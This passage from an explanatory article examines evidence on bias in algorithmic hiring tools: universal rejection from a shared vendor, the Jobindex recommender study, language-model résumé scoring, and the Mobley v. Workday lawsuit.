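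That calculation is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more applicants rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They then examined an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the number rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

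Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application. Two employers' models could therefore reject someone for the same result, even if the models were trained on different employees. The researchers also had Pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers simulated people applying somewhat more widely than they really had, it took 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

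Universal rejection makes any prejudice in a widely used model more harmful, because rejected applicants lose the other chances that inconsistent, independent recruiters would give them. Universal rejection is not in itself evidence of prejudice, since the people affected need not belong to any one group and some may have been unsuited to the jobs.

### Recruiters with and without a recommender

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a program has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the results for women and men across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

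The researchers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For each job, they compared the people the recruiter had contacted with the same number of the program's top recommendations.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
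| Recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.854 |

The program did worst, and recruiters who used it did best. Among the people those recruiters contacted, the ratio was 0.791 for those picked from the program's list and 0.876 for those the recruiters found afterwards in their own searches. The recruiters may have been compensating for a list with too few women, although Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them.

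The benefit of combining the two is uncertain because Jobindex did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The program's own ratio was slightly higher, at 0.710, for the jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, so those jobs may already have been a little more favourable to women.

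Jobindex trained the program on whether candidates had responded positively or negatively to a recruiter. The label therefore measures interest in a job rather than ability to do it, and exists only for people whom a recruiter chose to contact. Under Theorem 1, the program might have come to favour women if recruiters had contacted them only when they seemed especially likely to say yes. The program recommended fewer women, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because nobody knows whether recruiters behaved that way or what the program would have learned from less prejudiced recruiters.

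Kaya and Bogers suggest that the program may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. That is possible, but the ratio alone can't establish it. It compares all the women in the database with all the men, regardless of job, so a large number of vacancies for electricians and mechanics would lower it even without prejudice. The mix of vacancies probably doesn't fully explain the recruiters' choices. When the researchers compared women and men within 87 job categories, the recruiters favoured men in 85% of them. In childcare, for instance, women held 63.7% of the CVs but were contacted at 0.73 times the rate of men.

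Choosing more women did not seem to produce worse matches. The share of candidates who responded positively was very slightly higher for vacancies where the ratio was higher. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the records can't show whether the women it passed over would have done the jobs well.

### Language models without the employer's records

Some newer tools don't need an employer's past decisions. In August 2026, Workday offered customers a version of Spotlight in which a language model checks the applicant's résumé for each required qualification (Workday, 2026). Only applicants who meet all the basic requirements get an A or a B. Workday says its separate Skills Match score is based on how similar the skills in an application are to those in the job posting.

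When a program compares résumés with a list of requirements, prejudice can affect the list, even though past hiring decisions have no obvious way to enter the comparison. If a manager requires a qualification that the job doesn't need and that fewer members of B have, an accurate program will enforce that requirement. The language model may also have absorbed prejudices from the text and human feedback it was trained on.

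An and colleagues (2025) tested for prejudice of this second kind in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, and varied the candidates' apparent gender and race at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that, with a fixed cut-off score for hiring, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

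Because the researchers assigned identities at random, real differences in qualifications can't explain the gaps. This makes the experiment better evidence of unequal treatment than the records from Pymetrics or Jobindex, but not better evidence of its cause. The models could have picked up the penalty for Black men from prejudiced writing, and the advantage for women from their developers' efforts to prevent discrimination, but the experiment can't confirm either explanation. Nothing shows that the advantage for women grew out of a higher bar in past hiring, so it doesn't count as an example of bias reversal. Developers have since replaced all five models. The newer models may behave differently, as may a tool that checks qualifications one at a time instead of asking a model for an overall score.

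Audits of products in use usually compare groups of real applicants. For *Workday's Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, the consultancy Secretariat analysed the grades Spotlight gave Workday's own job applicants between September 2025 and February 2026. It found no evidence of disparate impact. The analysis covered the five job types with the most applications in the New York City area, and Workday cautions that results may differ elsewhere. The analysis also predates the version of Spotlight that uses a language model.

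Even a broader audit with the same result would not prove that a tool had inherited no prejudice. In the earlier variation where B's applicants were slightly weaker than A's, the manager's prejudice made the two groups' scores equal, so an audit would have given no reason to investigate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Court proceedings could reveal more about training data than vendors publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 in federal court in California, job applicants allege that Workday's job-screening software discriminated against people who were Black, female, disabled or over 40. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, calls it the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms in such software.

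In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screened out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

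The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and also asked the judge to break up the group that joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings, in which Workday argues that employers, not the company, decided whom to reject, and that no evidence shows its software scored most of that group. Workday also says the three features at issue (Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, a tool for finding past applicants) came from two companies and were trained on different data. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

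Because Workday argues that the data differed, the labels are relevant to whether the applicants can sue together. If Spotlight learned from recruiters' past choices while Skills Match only compared lists of skills, prejudice could have entered Spotlight but not Skills Match. Useful evidence would include what counted as a positive example, whether each employer's model was trained on its own records or on pooled records, and which version scored each applicant.

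An expert with the training data could also keep the inputs the same, change the label and measure how much the gap between groups changes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital program. If employers' own decisions trained their models, the expert could check whether employers with larger unexplained gaps in past hiring ended up with models that disadvantaged the same groups more. That would come closer to a direct test of bias inheritance than any of the studies above.

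The evidence so far falls well short of this. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features or the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison reveals little, because most applications fail everywhere. The relevant test is whether the gap in rejection rates between groups was wider at employers that used the software.

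The case may also end without establishing whether the software learned anyone's prejudice. The plaintiffs could win without proving that it did, because a disparate-impact claim doesn't require them to show how the software came to cause a disparity. Workday could also win on the ground that the employers made the final decisions.
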